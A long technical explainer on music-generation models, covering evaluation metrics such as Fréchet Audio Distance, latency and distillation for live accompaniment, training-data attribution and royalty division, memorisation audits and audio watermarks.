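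Preference training could also make a model less useful to producers. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) reports that votes on the same public comparison site depended mainly on how musical a clip sounded and much less on whether it matched the prompt. That is reasonable for casual listeners, but a producer who asked for a sparse bass part can't use a busy one, even if it sounds good. Modrzejewski and colleagues also cite evidence that some automatic judges use genre as a shortcut and score pop too highly. Apple would need preferences from people who do the work its tool is meant for, in more than one style of music.

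### Fréchet Audio Distance

Most research on music generators still reports Fréchet Audio Distance. An encoder network turns every clip into a list of numbers that describe its sound. The program summarises the generated clips by their average μ and their covariance Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. It does the same for a reference set of real recordings, and then calculates:

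FAD = ‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + tr(Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_gΣ_r)^½)

The letters g and r stand for generated and reference, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With only one number per clip, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the real recordings have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 0.25, and so does one with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The score therefore doesn't show whether a generator's clips are slightly off on average or too similar to one another.

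The result depends heavily on the encoder and the reference set. If the encoder captures little about vocal quality, for instance, the result won't reflect bad singing. Baker and Nistal report distances of about 0.51 for LiLAC, and Wu and colleagues report 1.25 for their main test of Adobe's model. The two groups used different encoders and recordings, so the lower figure doesn't show that LiLAC is better.

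Using too few clips can also make a good generator look bad. Suppose the encoder produces 128 independent numbers, each with a variance of 1, and the generator is perfect, so the true distance is 0. With 100 generated clips and 100 real ones, chance differences between the averages alone add 128 × (1/100 + 1/100), or 2.56, to the measured distance on average. With 10,000 clips in each set, they add less than 0.03.

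Even careful measurement reveals little about what people like. Modrzejewski and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found only a weak correlation between Fréchet Audio Distance and listeners' preferences for generated music. The same study proposed MAUVE Audio Divergence, which ranked systems more like listeners did, though the researchers checked it against only one collection of preferences. Kernel Audio Distance, another alternative, removes the bias from small samples but not the random variation. All three metrics describe whole collections, so a producer can't use them to choose between two clips. They are most useful for comparing versions of one model during development, with the encoder, reference set and number of clips held constant.

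### A listening test for musicians

Modrzejewski and colleagues recommend that a listening test start with a fixed rule for choosing the prompts and clips, so that the developers can't pick their favourites. Listeners shouldn't know which system made each clip, and each should hear the clips in a different random order at the same loudness. Several people should judge every clip. The researchers should then report a confidence interval for the difference between systems, allowing for the fact that ratings from one person, or of one clip, tend to be similar. They should also describe the listeners' musical training and how they recruited them.

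Baker and Nistal's test of LiLAC followed much of this advice. They mixed real recordings and deliberately poor examples in with the generated clips, without labels, and published intervals. The poor examples scored low, so the listeners were paying attention. But only 14 people rated audio quality and 11 rated the fit with the chords. The real recordings scored just 61.5 out of 100 for quality, and the test found no significant difference between them and any of the generated clips. The test may have been too small to detect a difference, so this result doesn't show that LiLAC sounds as good as a real instrument. The test does clearly show that adding chord control improves the fit, since those scores rose from 12.5 to more than 65.

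A hidden real recording makes sense there because each part had an original to compare it with. When a model invents a whole piece, there is no correct answer, so it works better to ask people which of two clips they prefer. Apple's listener ratings for Siri's voices would also suit music poorly, because people agree much more on whether speech is clear than on whether a bass line is good.

If Apple made a tool for musicians, it would also have to show that the controls cause what users hear. A producer who asks for four beats to the bar may get them only because the model usually generates music that way. A fair test would generate clips with and without the request, or with the opposite request, and measure the difference. For editing, listeners would need to check that everything outside the selected passage stayed the same.

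Researchers have begun to study the separate question of whether the tool helps musicians and producers finish songs, but Modrzejewski and colleagues note that the samples are small. If Apple wanted to test a bass generator for Logic Pro, it could ask a few dozen producers to bring unfinished songs, and randomly assign each song to the generator or the existing Session Player. Apple would record how many attempts each part took, how long the producer spent correcting it, and whether it was still in the song a week later. Because the producers would know which tool they were using, other musicians should rate the finished tracks without knowing which tool was used. They should hear the bass within the full mix, because a part that sounds impressive alone can easily interfere with the vocals.

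## How can a model generate music while someone plays?

The bass generator in that test could spend several seconds on each part because the producer would be waiting for it, but someone who is playing can't wait. The model has to produce sound without gaps and respond to the player soon enough for the response to make musical sense. A model can easily keep the sound going but still respond too late.

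### Keeping up and responding in time

A model generates audio fast enough to keep up if its real-time factor, the time it takes to generate some audio divided by the length of that audio, is below 1. Some papers invert the ratio, so that higher is better. Latency is the time between the player's action and the first sound that responds to it. Streaming generators make music in chunks and take in new information only when they start a chunk, so latency depends on chunk length as well as speed.

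Suppose a model makes music in two-second chunks and takes half a second to compute each one, which gives it a comfortable real-time factor of 0.25. To avoid a gap, the program starts computing each chunk half a second before the previous one ends. If a guitarist changes chord just after that computation starts, the new chunk still uses the old chord. The previous chunk's last half second and the whole new chunk must play before the model responds, so the response arrives 2.5 seconds after the change, or five beats at 120 beats a minute. If the guitarist changes chord just before the computation starts, the delay is only half a second.

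The longest wait is therefore the chunk length plus the computing time. Shorter chunks reduce it, but the computing time doesn't shrink in proportion, because the model has to process the recent music and run all its steps however short the chunk is. Suppose 0.3 seconds of the computing time is fixed, and each second of audio adds another 0.1:

| Chunk length | Computing time | Real-time factor | Longest wait |
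|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.50 s | 0.25 | 2.50 s (5 beats) |
| 1 s | 0.40 s | 0.40 | 1.40 s (2.8 beats) |
| 0.5 s | 0.35 s | 0.70 | 0.85 s (1.7 beats) |
| 0.25 s | 0.325 s | 1.30 | falls behind |

Shorter chunks can also make the music worse. *Live Music Diffusion Models* (Novack, Brade and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of a model with chunks of roughly 2.2 seconds and under half a second. With the shorter chunks, the score for following a requested melody fell from 0.27 to 0.21, and the score for following changes in loudness from 0.45 to 0.38.

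An accompaniment also has to fit what the player is doing at the same moment. Future visibility is the offset from the start of the passage a chunk accompanies to the latest input the model can use to generate that chunk. In the example it is zero, so the model receives input only up to the start of the passage. It then needs half a second to compute its part, so the accompaniment comes in one beat late. With a future visibility of one second, the model would also receive the first second of the passage before generating its part. The accompaniment should fit better, but it would come in at least 1.5 seconds late.

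To play in time, the model needs a negative future visibility. At minus half a second, it uses only what was played up to half a second before the passage begins, predicts what the player will do, and has the accompaniment ready on the beat. The accompaniment is on time when the prediction is right, but the model can still take up to 2.5 seconds to respond to an unexpected chord. *Streaming Generation for Music Accompaniment* (2025) compares this approach to the Smith predictor, a method engineers use to control machinery that responds after a delay.

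A model can keep time with the music less well when it has to predict ahead. In *LiveBand*, Pasini, Nistal and colleagues (2026) tested how well the beats of the model from that paper matched those of the music it accompanied. Real recordings scored 0.60. The model scored 0.30 without predicting ahead and 0.19 when it had to predict one second ahead.

A faster tempo also leaves the model less time. A sixteenth note lasts 125 milliseconds at 120 beats a minute but only 83 at 180. *Real-Time Language Model Jamming* (2026), which studies a system that generates notes rather than audio, reports that a faster tempo can make the schedule impossible to meet.

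### Cutting the number of steps

A diffusion model that takes 50 steps can't simply take two, because its first predictions are averages of many possible results. Consistency distillation changes what the network predicts. It starts with a trained model, the teacher, which moves from noise to music in many small steps. A second network, the student, learns to jump from any point on the teacher's path straight to the end. For a flow-matching teacher, training reduces this error:

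loss = average of ‖f(yₜ, t) − f⁻(ŷᵤ, u)‖²

Here yₜ is a mixture of noise and a recording, as before. The time u is slightly later than t, and ŷᵤ is the point the teacher reaches at time u in one step from yₜ. The student is f, and f⁻ is a slowly updated copy of it that serves as the target. The loss is low when the student gives the same result from both points.

As Modrzejewski and colleagues point out, a useless network that always outputs the same thing would also meet the agreement requirement. The design therefore fixes f(y, 1) = y, so the student returns its input unchanged at the end of the path. Training then extends this correct result back to earlier points on the path. In the earlier example with one number, the teacher went from 0.5 through 0.375, 0.305 and 0.425 to 1. The student learns to output 1 from 0.425, then from 0.305, and eventually goes from the starting value of 0.5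 to 1 in a single step.

The jump is hardest to learn where a small change in the noise greatly changes the result. In the example, a starting value just above 0 should end at +1 and one just below 0 should end at −1, but a real network tends to blur the boundary. Many systems therefore take a few steps instead of one. They add some noise back to the first result and jump again.

Adversarial post-training is another way to get good results from few steps. It trains an existing model further with the help of a discriminator, a network that scores how real a clip sounds. In the version that Novack and colleagues use, the discriminator D compares a generated clip with a real one:

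discriminator's loss = average of log(1 + exp(D(generated) − D(real)))

generator's loss = average of log(1 + exp(D(real) − D(generated)))

If both clips get the same score, both losses are 0.69. If the real clip scores 2 points higher, the discriminator's loss falls to 0.13 and the generator's rises to 2.13, so training pushes the generator to close the gap. Consistency distillation can only teach the student to imitate the teacher, including its faults, whereas the discriminator compares the student's output with real recordings. Unlike preference alignment, this method needs no ratings from listeners. Pasini and colleagues use the same two losses from the start of training and add no later stage.

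Novack and colleagues gave an ordinary diffusion model both streaming and adversarial training. The time to compute a chunk on a workstation graphics card fell from 0.11 seconds with 50 steps to 0.03 with eight, and the Fréchet distance from real music fell from 61 to 36. Google's first Magenta RealTime had a distance of 72 but matched text prompts better, scoring 0.35 against their model's 0.29. Saving 0.08 seconds hardly changes the longest wait when chunks last about two seconds, so the gain is more useful when it allows shorter chunks.

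Developers can also distil a model directly into a streaming one. *Four important ISMIR 2026 papers (for me)* (Pons, 2026) describes a method in which a slow teacher model generates music and a student model learns to produce it one chunk at a time.

### Remembering the music so far

Each chunk has to continue the one before it, in the same musical key and at the same tempo. A transformer does this by storing vectors, called keys and values, for every frame it has processed, so that it can use earlier frames without recomputing them. In a long session this cache would eventually fill the memory, so streaming models delete the oldest frames from it as new ones arrive.

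A model can use information from well before the short window that each of its layers covers. In the larger version of Magenta RealTime 2, Google's current live model, each layer looks back 25 frames, or one second. The second layer reads values that already contain information from one second earlier, so it reaches back two seconds, and each further layer adds another second. According to Google DeepMind's *Model Card for Magenta RealTime 2* (2026), the 20 layers together reach back 20 seconds. The smaller version reaches almost as far with 12 layers of 41 frames each.

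Deleting old frames makes the output deteriorate, and Google mentions ringing and feedback as examples. This happens because transformers learn during training to direct much of their attention to the first few frames, whatever those frames contain. The remedy is an attention sink, an entry that receives this attention instead and stays in the cache permanently.

Diffusion models need another change before they can benefit from a cache. Normally the network processes the earlier music again at every step, together with the noisy new chunk, so the values it computes for the earlier music keep changing. Novack and colleagues kept the earlier music free of noise and blocked attention from it to the new chunk. Its values then stay the same across steps, so the program computes them only once per chunk. This made each run of the network 20 to 25% faster.

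A fixed window also limits what a model can repeat. A model with a 20-second memory can keep a groove going indefinitely, but it can't bring back a chorus from two minutes ago unless the player or a separate plan supplies it.

Errors can also build up, because developers usually train a model to continue real recordings, but in use it continues its own output. If a bass note comes slightly late, the model bases the next one partly on it, and the bass line can gradually drift off the beat. Novack and colleagues therefore had their model generate several chunks in a row during training and the discriminator evaluate about 30 seconds at once. Over two minutes, this greatly reduced the decline they measured without it.

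Pasini and colleagues avoided the problem differently. Their model, LiveBand, never receives its own earlier output as input. At each step it gets the live music and fresh noise, and only its internal values connect one frame to the next. It predicts about 93 milliseconds ahead, so it has that long to compute and decode each frame. LiveBand did better than earlier systems on automatic measures of quality and beat alignment, and the researchers trained it in about a week on one consumer graphics card.

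### An experiment with live accompaniment

In *Towards Real-Time Human-AI Musical Co-Performance*, Karchkhadze and Dubnov (2026) connected a latent diffusion model to Max/MSP, a program many musicians use to build their own instruments and effects. Max/MSP records the player and sends the sound to a server, which can run on the same computer or a remote one. The model returns a bass, drum, guitar or piano part to accompany the player. It has 257 million parameters and was trained on Slakh2100, a collection of music synthesised from MIDI files.

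The model works on a six-second window that moves forward 1.5 seconds at a time. It computes the next chunk of music while the current one plays, so it has to predict the music from 1.5 to 3 seconds after the last sound it received. To train it for this, the researchers hid the end of the accompanying music. When the player changes something, the accompaniment can take up to 3 seconds to respond, which is six beats at 120 beats a minute.

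Karchkhadze and Dubnov compared the original model, which runs its network ten times per chunk, with a distilled version that runs it twice. The times below are averages for a full cycle, and each had to be under 1.5 seconds:

| Where the model ran | Original | Distilled | Time spent sending audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's Windows computer (RTX 2070) | 1.40 s | 0.36 s | 0.04 s |
| The player's Mac (M2) | 1.26 s | 0.33 s | 0.04 s |
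| A Mac (M2) elsewhere in San Diego | 1.43 s | 0.51 s | 0.21 s |
| A server in Paris (RTX A6000), with the player in San Diego | 0.98 s | 0.59 s | 0.38 s |

The original model responded fastest when it ran on the Paris server. After distillation, the player's own Mac responded much faster than the server, despite having a less powerful processor. The distilled model needed so little computing that the network connection accounted for most of the server's response time. Long distances will remain a problem for remote generation even if processors improve.

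All these times were within the limit, but some only narrowly. An average of 1.43 seconds leaves 0.07 seconds to spare, and a single late chunk causes an audible gap. When the researchers halved the step to 0.75 seconds, the original model on the Paris server was too slow at 0.89 seconds, while the distilled one took 0.50. Neither was fast enough on that server for a 0.375-second step. The M2 Mac's timings suggest that the distilled model could barely keep up with that step when run locally, which would reduce the longest wait to 0.75 seconds. But the researchers didn't train the model for such short steps, so the quality of its output with them is unknown.

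Quality was the weaker part of the result. When the model could hear the whole passage before accompanying it, its parts fitted the music about as well as the real parts did. When it had to predict ahead, its beat alignment was only modestly better than that of unrelated recordings, and the distilled version's was close to that of the unrelated recordings. Audio quality also fell, again more for the distilled version. The measurements were automatic and used existing recordings, so they don't show whether musicians would want to adapt to the accompaniment or how they would do so.

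Generating notes instead of audio makes live accompaniment easier because it takes far less computation. The Korea Times' *'AI artists' perform improvised music at Jarasum Jazz Festival* (2026) reported on 12 performances in October with models from KAIST, a South Korean university. One model improvised solos in response to the musicians and played them on a real piano with motorised keys. The report shows that such systems can play a whole concert, but it is based on the university's own account and doesn't measure how well they played. A Session Player in Logic Pro could do something similar for a producer if it responded to live playing.

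### Google's Magenta RealTime 2

Magenta RealTime 2, which Google released in June 2026, is probably the best current example of a live music model that runs on ordinary computers. It is an autoregressive model rather than a diffusion model. The first version generated two-second chunks and took about 3 seconds to respond. The new one generates 40-millisecond frames of 12 tokens each and takes in the player's notes and the requested style at every frame. Google puts its latency at about 200 milliseconds. The frame length accounts for only 40 milliseconds of that, and most of the delay comes from computing, decoding and the sound buffers.

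A delay of 200 milliseconds is 0.4 of a beat at 120 beats a minute. That is fine for changing the style, but a pianist would notice it on every note. Google trained the model to follow individual drum hits, but the response came too late for this to be practical, so players can only switch the drums off. For other instruments, a player can hold down a chord and let the model decide when to strike the notes. The delay should matter less then, because the player isn't setting the rhythm.

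The model can't yet take live audio from a performance as input, which Google describes as future work. Google's earlier models had a partial solution, which *Live Music Models* (2025) calls audio injection. The program mixes the player's sound into the recent music that the model is continuing, so the model may pick up the melody or harmony. But the model treats the player's sound as earlier music to continue and doesn't generate a separate part to accompany it.

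### On the device or on a server

To run live on an iPhone or Mac, a model has to fit in memory, and the processor has to read its parameters quickly enough to keep up with the music. The larger version of Magenta RealTime 2 has 2.4 billion parameters, which take up 4.8 gigabytes at two bytes each. The processor reads all of them for every frame, 25 times a second, so the memory has to deliver 120 gigabytes a second. Google says this version needs at least an M3 Pro or M2 Max chip to run live.

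Storing a model's parameters less precisely helps it run faster. An independent developer who published a compressed version of Google's model found that the original took about 49 milliseconds per frame on an M1 Pro, over the 40-millisecond limit, and the audio kept dropping out. Storing each parameter in one byte shrank the file to 2.6 gigabytes, and loading it took 12 to 15 milliseconds, with almost no audible difference. Memory speed can't explain all of the improvement, because the chip's rated 200 gigabytes a second should load even the original in 24 milliseconds. But the result suggests that compression could let older Macs run a model of this size.

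The smaller version, with 230 million parameters, needs about 0.46 gigabytes of memory and 11.5 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Google lists only Macs for live use, but a recent iPhone could probably run it, since Siri's speech system uses about a billion parameters at a time on the iPhone 17 Pro. The decoder and the network that interprets the requested style would also need memory.

Power may be a bigger obstacle on a phone. A musician might play for an hour, much longer than the few seconds Siri speaks. If generation used 5 watts, a 15-watt-hour battery would last three hours at most, even with the screen off. An iPhone has no fan, so it slows down when it gets hot, and a model that only just keeps up at first would then leave gaps in the music. Apple would need to test long sessions on a warm phone as well as short ones on a cool phone.

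A server avoids these limits and can run a much larger model. Google's first live models need over 40 gigabytes of memory, according to Novack and colleagues, which is more than many Macs have. But the connection to a server adds delay and may be unreliable. The server also has to reserve computing power for each player throughout a session, whereas generating a finished song uses that power only briefly.

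Lyria RealTime, Google's live model for developers, runs on Google's servers and shows some of the practical problems of live generation. *DEMON* (2026) notes that changes take effect only at the start of a chunk, so the minimum delay is two seconds. *MazzikaAI* (2026) describes an accompaniment system for Arabic music that uses Lyria RealTime. The system has to reconnect to change the tempo, and it reconnects automatically when the connection drops. Google's developer page, *Lyria RealTime 實驗功能*, still described the model as experimental in April 2026.

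The right choice for Apple would depend on the product. Exercise music that follows a heart rate could come from a server, because the heart rate changes slowly and a delay of a few seconds wouldn't matter. The device could also store some music in advance in case the connection failed. A new passage between two songs in AutoMix wouldn't have to be generated live, because the next song is usually known minutes ahead. An instrument or accompanist in Logic Pro would almost certainly have to run on the Mac, because the connection delay alone could use up the time available. Logic Pro could still send a finished take to a larger model on a server for a better version of the part.

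RuntimeWire's phrase "real-time streaming" fits any of the live uses, and it doesn't indicate whether Apple plans to run the model on its devices or on servers. Apple's work on Siri's voices shows that the company can make small, fast audio models. But Siri can answer after the user finishes speaking, while an accompanist has to play along with the musician and predict what comes next.

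## Can generated music be traced to the recordings behind it?

A generated accompaniment can depend on thousands of training recordings. RuntimeWire lists attribution among the research problems in the London job. Attribution can mean determining which recordings influenced an output, whether the output copies one of them, whether a machine made it, or who should be credited or paid.

The answers don't depend on one another. A generated disco bass line can be heavily influenced by hundreds of disco records without copying any of them. A detector can establish that a machine made the bass line without identifying any of those records. Even a complete list of influences wouldn't determine who gets paid, because that also depends on contracts and on the rule for dividing the money. Modrzejewski and colleagues treat memorisation, attribution and detection as separate problems, each with its own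 methods.

### What influence means

Researchers usually define a recording's influence by what would change if the developers had left it out of training. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Copyright*, measure the change in how probable the model finds the output. For a diffusion model, one can use the loss (the error in predicting the noise) instead:

influence of a recording = loss on the output without it − loss on the output with it

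Suppose the loss on the bass line is 0.400 for the full model and 0.404 for a model trained without one particular record. That record's influence is the difference, 0.004. A negative influence would mean that the record made this bass line less likely.

Measuring this directly requires a new training run for every recording. The 20,000 hours of music that Tal and colleagues used equal about 400,000 three-minute songs. At one day per run, that would take almost 1,100 years. The results would also be noisy, because two runs on the same music produce slightly different models.

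The definition itself can understate a recording's influence. If a training set contains two nearly identical recordings of a song, removing either one changes little, because the model can still learn from the other. Both get a score near zero, although the model may depend heavily on the pair. Large models have a lot of this redundancy. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, retrained an image generator from scratch after removing a random 40% of its training images. Starting from the same noise, the retrained model still made pictures strikingly similar to the original model's.

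### Estimating influence without retraining

The most common estimates use gradients, which measure how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect the loss. Training on a recording adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on that recording. If the same adjustment also lowers the loss on the generated bass line, the recording probably helped to produce it.

Suppose a model has only two parameters. The gradient for the bass line is (2, 1), and the gradients for three training recordings are (6, 0) for A, (0, 6) for B and (0.6, 0.8) for C. The simplest score multiplies matching entries and adds the results, which gives 12 for A, 6 for B and 2 for C. With a step size of 0.01, one training step on A would lower the loss on the bass line by about 0.12.

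A's score is high partly because its gradient is long, which can happen when a recording is unusual or the model predicts it badly. Some methods therefore divide each score by the length of the recording's gradient. The lengths for A, B and C are 6, 6 and 1, so their scores become 2, 1 and 2, and C now has the same score as A.

Influence functions make a different correction. They allow for the fact that the rest of the training set holds some parameters more firmly in place than others:

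influence ≈ (1/n) gᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

Here g is the gradient for the output, gᵢ is the gradient for the recording, and n is the number of recordings. H is the Hessian, a table of how the gradients change as the parameters change. If H has 6 for the first parameter, 1 for the second and zeros elsewhere, the scores before dividing by n are 2 for A, 6 for B and 1 for C, so B now comes first.

For a model with 400 million parameters, the full table would have 160 quadrillion entries, so practical methods compress the gradients and approximate H. Diffusion makes this harder because the gradients also depend on the noise level. A recording might strongly influence the early steps but barely affect the later ones.

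Unlearning is another way to estimate which recordings influenced an output. Researchers make a copy of the model unlearn the generated output by adjusting its parameters to raise the loss on that output. They then check which training recordings the copy has also become worse at predicting. This takes one round of unlearning per output, rather than removing each training recording in turn, but the program still has to test every recording afterwards. *No Encore* (2025) applies the same kind of unlearning to MusicGen, but instead to remove music whose owners have opted out.

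Serrà and colleagues, who work at Sony, score each recording by the relative change in its loss:

score = average of (new loss − old loss) / (new loss + old loss)

A rise in loss from 0.10 to 0.20 scores 0.33, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 scores only 0.09. The researchers use the same noise for both models because the loss can vary more with the noise than with the unlearning. Their method clearly beat earlier ones on three collections of images, but they didn't test it on music. It also assumes that if forgetting the output raises the model's loss on a recording, forgetting the recording would raise its loss on the output, which is only approximately true.

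### How accurate are the estimates?

In the most direct test on generated audio, the estimates ranked artists barely better than chance. In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) further trained Stable Audio Open, an earlier open model from Stability AI, on 475 tracks by 22 artists. They repeated the training 22 times, leaving out one artist's catalogue each time, and measured how the loss changed on 200 generated clips. Removing a catalogue raised the loss in 97.6% of cases, by 0.0042 on average, so the artists' influence was small but real.

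They compared these measurements with two gradient-based estimates, called EKFAC and D-TRAK:

| Test by Zhang and colleagues | EKFAC | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the order of the artists (1 is perfect, 0 is none) | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Linear correlation with the measured influence | 0.188 | 0.177 |
| Median size of the estimate's response to a change in measured influence | 7,966 | 5.25 |
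| Artists whose scores tended to move the wrong way | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |

The two methods look equally good on the first two rows, but their scores differ in scale by a factor of more than 1,000. This factor varies between artists, and for some it has the opposite sign, so it does not cancel out when a pool is divided into shares, as a constant factor would.

Some of the disagreement may come from the measurements. For each artist, Zhang and colleagues trained only one model without that artist's music, so random differences between training runs could have hidden part of the effect. They also measured influence only from the additional training, not from the much larger collection on which Stability AI had originally trained the model.

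Estimates have been more accurate for models that generate notes rather than audio. In *ARIA*, Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026) report correlations with retraining of 0.089 to 0.318 for four methods on a piano model. Deng and colleagues call the agreement in their own tests of such models reasonably high and consider royalties based on such estimates feasible. But even a correlation of 0.318 would leave most of the variation unexplained, and audio models have to learn far more than which note comes next.

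The scores do contain useful information about large groups of recordings. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, trained two sizes each of MusicGen and another token model, InspireMusic, on 30,000 ten-second segments. For a given prompt, they removed the 3,000 segments with the highest scores specific to that prompt and retrained the models. In all four models, this made the prompt's own outputs less probable than removing 3,000 random segments did, and it affected those outputs more than similar outputs from other prompts.

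Han and colleagues also found that some segments scored highly for almost every output. This common component made up 1% to 65% of the variation in the scores, depending on the method and model. If royalties were based on the raw scores, the owners of those segments would keep earning them whatever the user asked for.

Record companies usually can't see a commercial model's parameters, so they would need methods that work from its output alone. In *TrueMuse*, Yu and Liu (2026) tested such methods with 648 fine-tuned models and 95,456 generated samples. Performance varied so much between settings that the methods aren't yet a dependable way to check a company's claims.

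### Why similar sound doesn't prove influence

Looking for the training recordings that sound most like the output would avoid these calculations, but similarity is not reliable evidence of influence. Two songs can share a chord progression because thousands of songs use it, and a song may closely resemble an output without having been in the training set. A model might also learn from a jazz record how a cymbal fades and use that knowledge in a rock song, where no listener would notice the jazz record's influence.

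Deng and colleagues found that similarity and estimated influence agreed on the few most influential pieces but matched poorly overall. Some pieces that resembled the output had a negative estimated influence. Han and colleagues grouped outputs by which training segments influenced them, and two outputs in the same group shared a genre at most 20% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. Errors in the influence estimates may explain part of this mismatch. Even so, similarity is better suited to finding possible copies than to dividing money among everyone whose music trained the model.

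### Dividing a royalty pool

Suppose the bass line earns $900 for the owners of recordings A, B and C, and a company divides the money in proportion to their scores. The shares depend heavily on the scoring rule:

| Scoring rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient score (12, 6, 2) | $540 | $270 | $90 |
| Divided by gradient length (2, 1, 2) | $360 | $180 | $360 |
| Influence function (2, 6, 1) | $200 | $600 | $100 |
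| Simple score minus each recording's average over all outputs (2, 6, 2) | $180 | $540 | $180 |
| Simple score, with shares below 15% removed (12, 6, 0) | $600 | $300 | $0 |

The fourth row assumes that A scores 10 on an average output and the others score 0. Subtracting the average simplifies the method that Han and colleagues propose. They suggest that the common component is closer to a general payment for training than to a royalty on one song. Their more detailed version also subtracts what similar outputs have in common, so the result depends on how the outputs are grouped. Grouping by influence instead of genre changed between 20% and 57% of the 50 highest-scoring segments.

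A cut-off matters even more with a realistic number of recordings. Suppose 10 recordings score 50 each and 100,000 others score 0.01 each. Without a cut-off, the large group receives $600 of the $900, or 0.6 cents per recording, and the top 10 receive $30 each. With a cut-off at 1, the top 10 receive $90 each and the others receive nothing. The tiny scores may be mostly noise, and making such small payments could cost more than the payments are worth, but together the low-scoring recordings might account for most of what the model learned. Deng and colleagues' simulations also show that the choice of rule can make artists' incomes more concentrated or more equal.

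Zhang and colleagues propose relying less on royalties when the scores are unreliable. In their model, artists dislike unpredictable income, and the suggested royalty rate is I/α, where I measures how well the score predicts the true contribution, from 0 to 1, and α is the artist's aversion to risk. With α at 2, the rate would be 50% if the scores were perfect, but it is only about 2.4% at the accuracy they measured for a typical artist. The rest of the payment would be a fixed fee. At most one of the 22 artists had scores accurate enough for royalties to be the better choice.

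This formula assumes that the company wants payments to follow contributions. If it cares only about profit, a fixed fee is its best choice under the same model, even when attribution is perfect. A fixed fee is easier to administer and doesn't depend on disputed scores, but it doesn't automatically grow when a product succeeds. If Apple released a generator in the next year or two, fixed fees, perhaps with a share of total revenue divided by a simple agreed rule, would be easier to defend than a separate royalty for each training song.

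### Keeping a record of the inputs

A company can avoid part of the problem by logging the music it gives the model for each generation. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes MixAudio, a generator from the Korean company Neutune that takes only audio as input. The system logs both the short reference recording that guides the sound of each new stem and the mix of existing stems that guides the harmony.

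A log shows that a recording was used as an input, but not that it affected the result. The researchers therefore swapped one input at a time and regenerated the stem. When they replaced the reference, the stem's similarity in timbre to the new reference rose from 0.63 to 0.89, and its similarity to the old one fell from 0.92 to 0.64. When they replaced the existing mix, the harmony followed the new mix and the timbre hardly changed. They propose crediting the owner of the recording for the reference and the owner of the composition for the mix.

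The approach would suit a tool in Logic Pro, where a producer might choose a reference from a licensed library and ask for a bass part in that style. Apple could pay the reference's owner without estimating anything. But the log wouldn't cover the recordings used to train the model to play bass, so their owners would have to be paid another way.

### Memorisation

A model has memorised a recording if it can reproduce a recognisable part of it from what it learned in training. Memorisation is rarer than influence, and more serious because a Munich court has ruled that such copying infringes copyright, though the judgment isn't final.

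The rate depends partly on how researchers look for copies. Developers of MusicGen compared tokens, and counted a match when at least 80% were the same. That can catch a copied recording but is likely to miss the same tune on a different instrument, because the tokens describe the exact sound. For music written as notes, *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025) compares melodies instead:

similarity = 1 − (changes needed to turn one melody into the other / length of the melody)

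A 20-note melody that needs three changes to match the closest training melody scores 0.85. The method then scores the second-closest training melody. If that score is also about 0.85, the tune is probably a common pattern, but if it is 0.40, the model more likely copied the closest melody.

In one of the more careful audits, Kim and colleagues used four search methods to compare 994 stems from MixAudio with its training set. Three of the researchers then listened to the 171 stems that at least one method had flagged, and confirmed 32 matches, or 3.2% of the total. In 31 of these, the training set contained a second copy of the recording the user had supplied as a reference, so the model may simply have followed the reference. Only one match, or 0.1% of all the stems, was a clear reproduction of music the user hadn't supplied.

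These rates are minimums, because nobody listened to the stems that no method had flagged. The audit left out bass and drums, and the model doesn't generate vocals. The listeners were judging their own company's product, but they didn't know which method had flagged each stem.

The audit also showed that some common tests can miss almost every match. Neutune's own search method, which compares compositions, found 29 of the 32 matches but also raised 30 false alarms. CLAP, a general audio encoder often used for this purpose, found one match. The MusicGen test found none and flagged four unrelated stems. A developer that reports no memorisation may therefore have used a test that couldn't detect it.

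Whether a model copies a recording also depends on its inputs. The one clear reproduction recurred in all eight attempts when the researchers used the same inputs, but never when they removed the existing mix. Kim and colleagues note that *Bob's Confetti* (2025) drew training songs out of released models with lyrics alone. *YuE* (2025), which describes an open song generator, compared 1,200 training samples with 1,200 generated ones and found that even the closest pairs were less alike than cover versions of the same song. It didn't report a rate of copying, so its result can't be compared directly with the 0.1%.

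Developers can also try to prevent copying during generation. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) describes a method that steers sampling away from memorised content, much as Apple's guidance gradients steer it towards a target. Apple could combine this method with a search of the training set before a user exports a song.

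### Watermarks and detectors

A watermark is a faint pattern that the developer adds to generated sound so that a program can recognise it later. In a simple version, the program multiplies the recording by the known pattern and adds up the results. The music itself mostly cancels out, while the pattern accumulates:

average detection score = a√n

Here a is the strength of the pattern relative to the music, and n is the number of measurements. The score is measured in standard deviations of the scores that unmarked music would produce by chance. Ten seconds of sound at 16,000 measurements a second contains 160,000 measurements, so a pattern at 1% of the music's strength would score 0.01 × √160,000, or 4, on average. With the threshold at 3, the program would miss about 16% of marked clips and wrongly flag about one unmarked clip in 740.

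If compression halved the pattern's strength, the average score would fall to 2 and the program would miss about 84%. Cutting the clip to a quarter of its length would have the same effect. A small change of speed could be worse, since the pattern would no longer line up. Modern systems train neural networks to add and find marks that survive such changes, so these figures illustrate the problem and don't measure any product. Apple would need to test its own watermark after the edits producers make, including mixing the generated stem with other instruments.

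Watermarks can also help show what a model was trained on. *Bob's Confetti* cites research in which inaudible watermarks in training recordings reliably reappeared in a model's output. A record company could watermark its catalogue and look for the watermark in generated songs. Finding it would be good evidence that the model had trained on the catalogue, but wouldn't show how much any one recording had contributed.

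Developers train a detector on real and generated music until it learns the traces that generators leave, such as small regularities from the decoder. It doesn't need a watermark, so it can check songs from companies that don't add one, but it may fail on songs from a new generator or if editing has hidden the traces.

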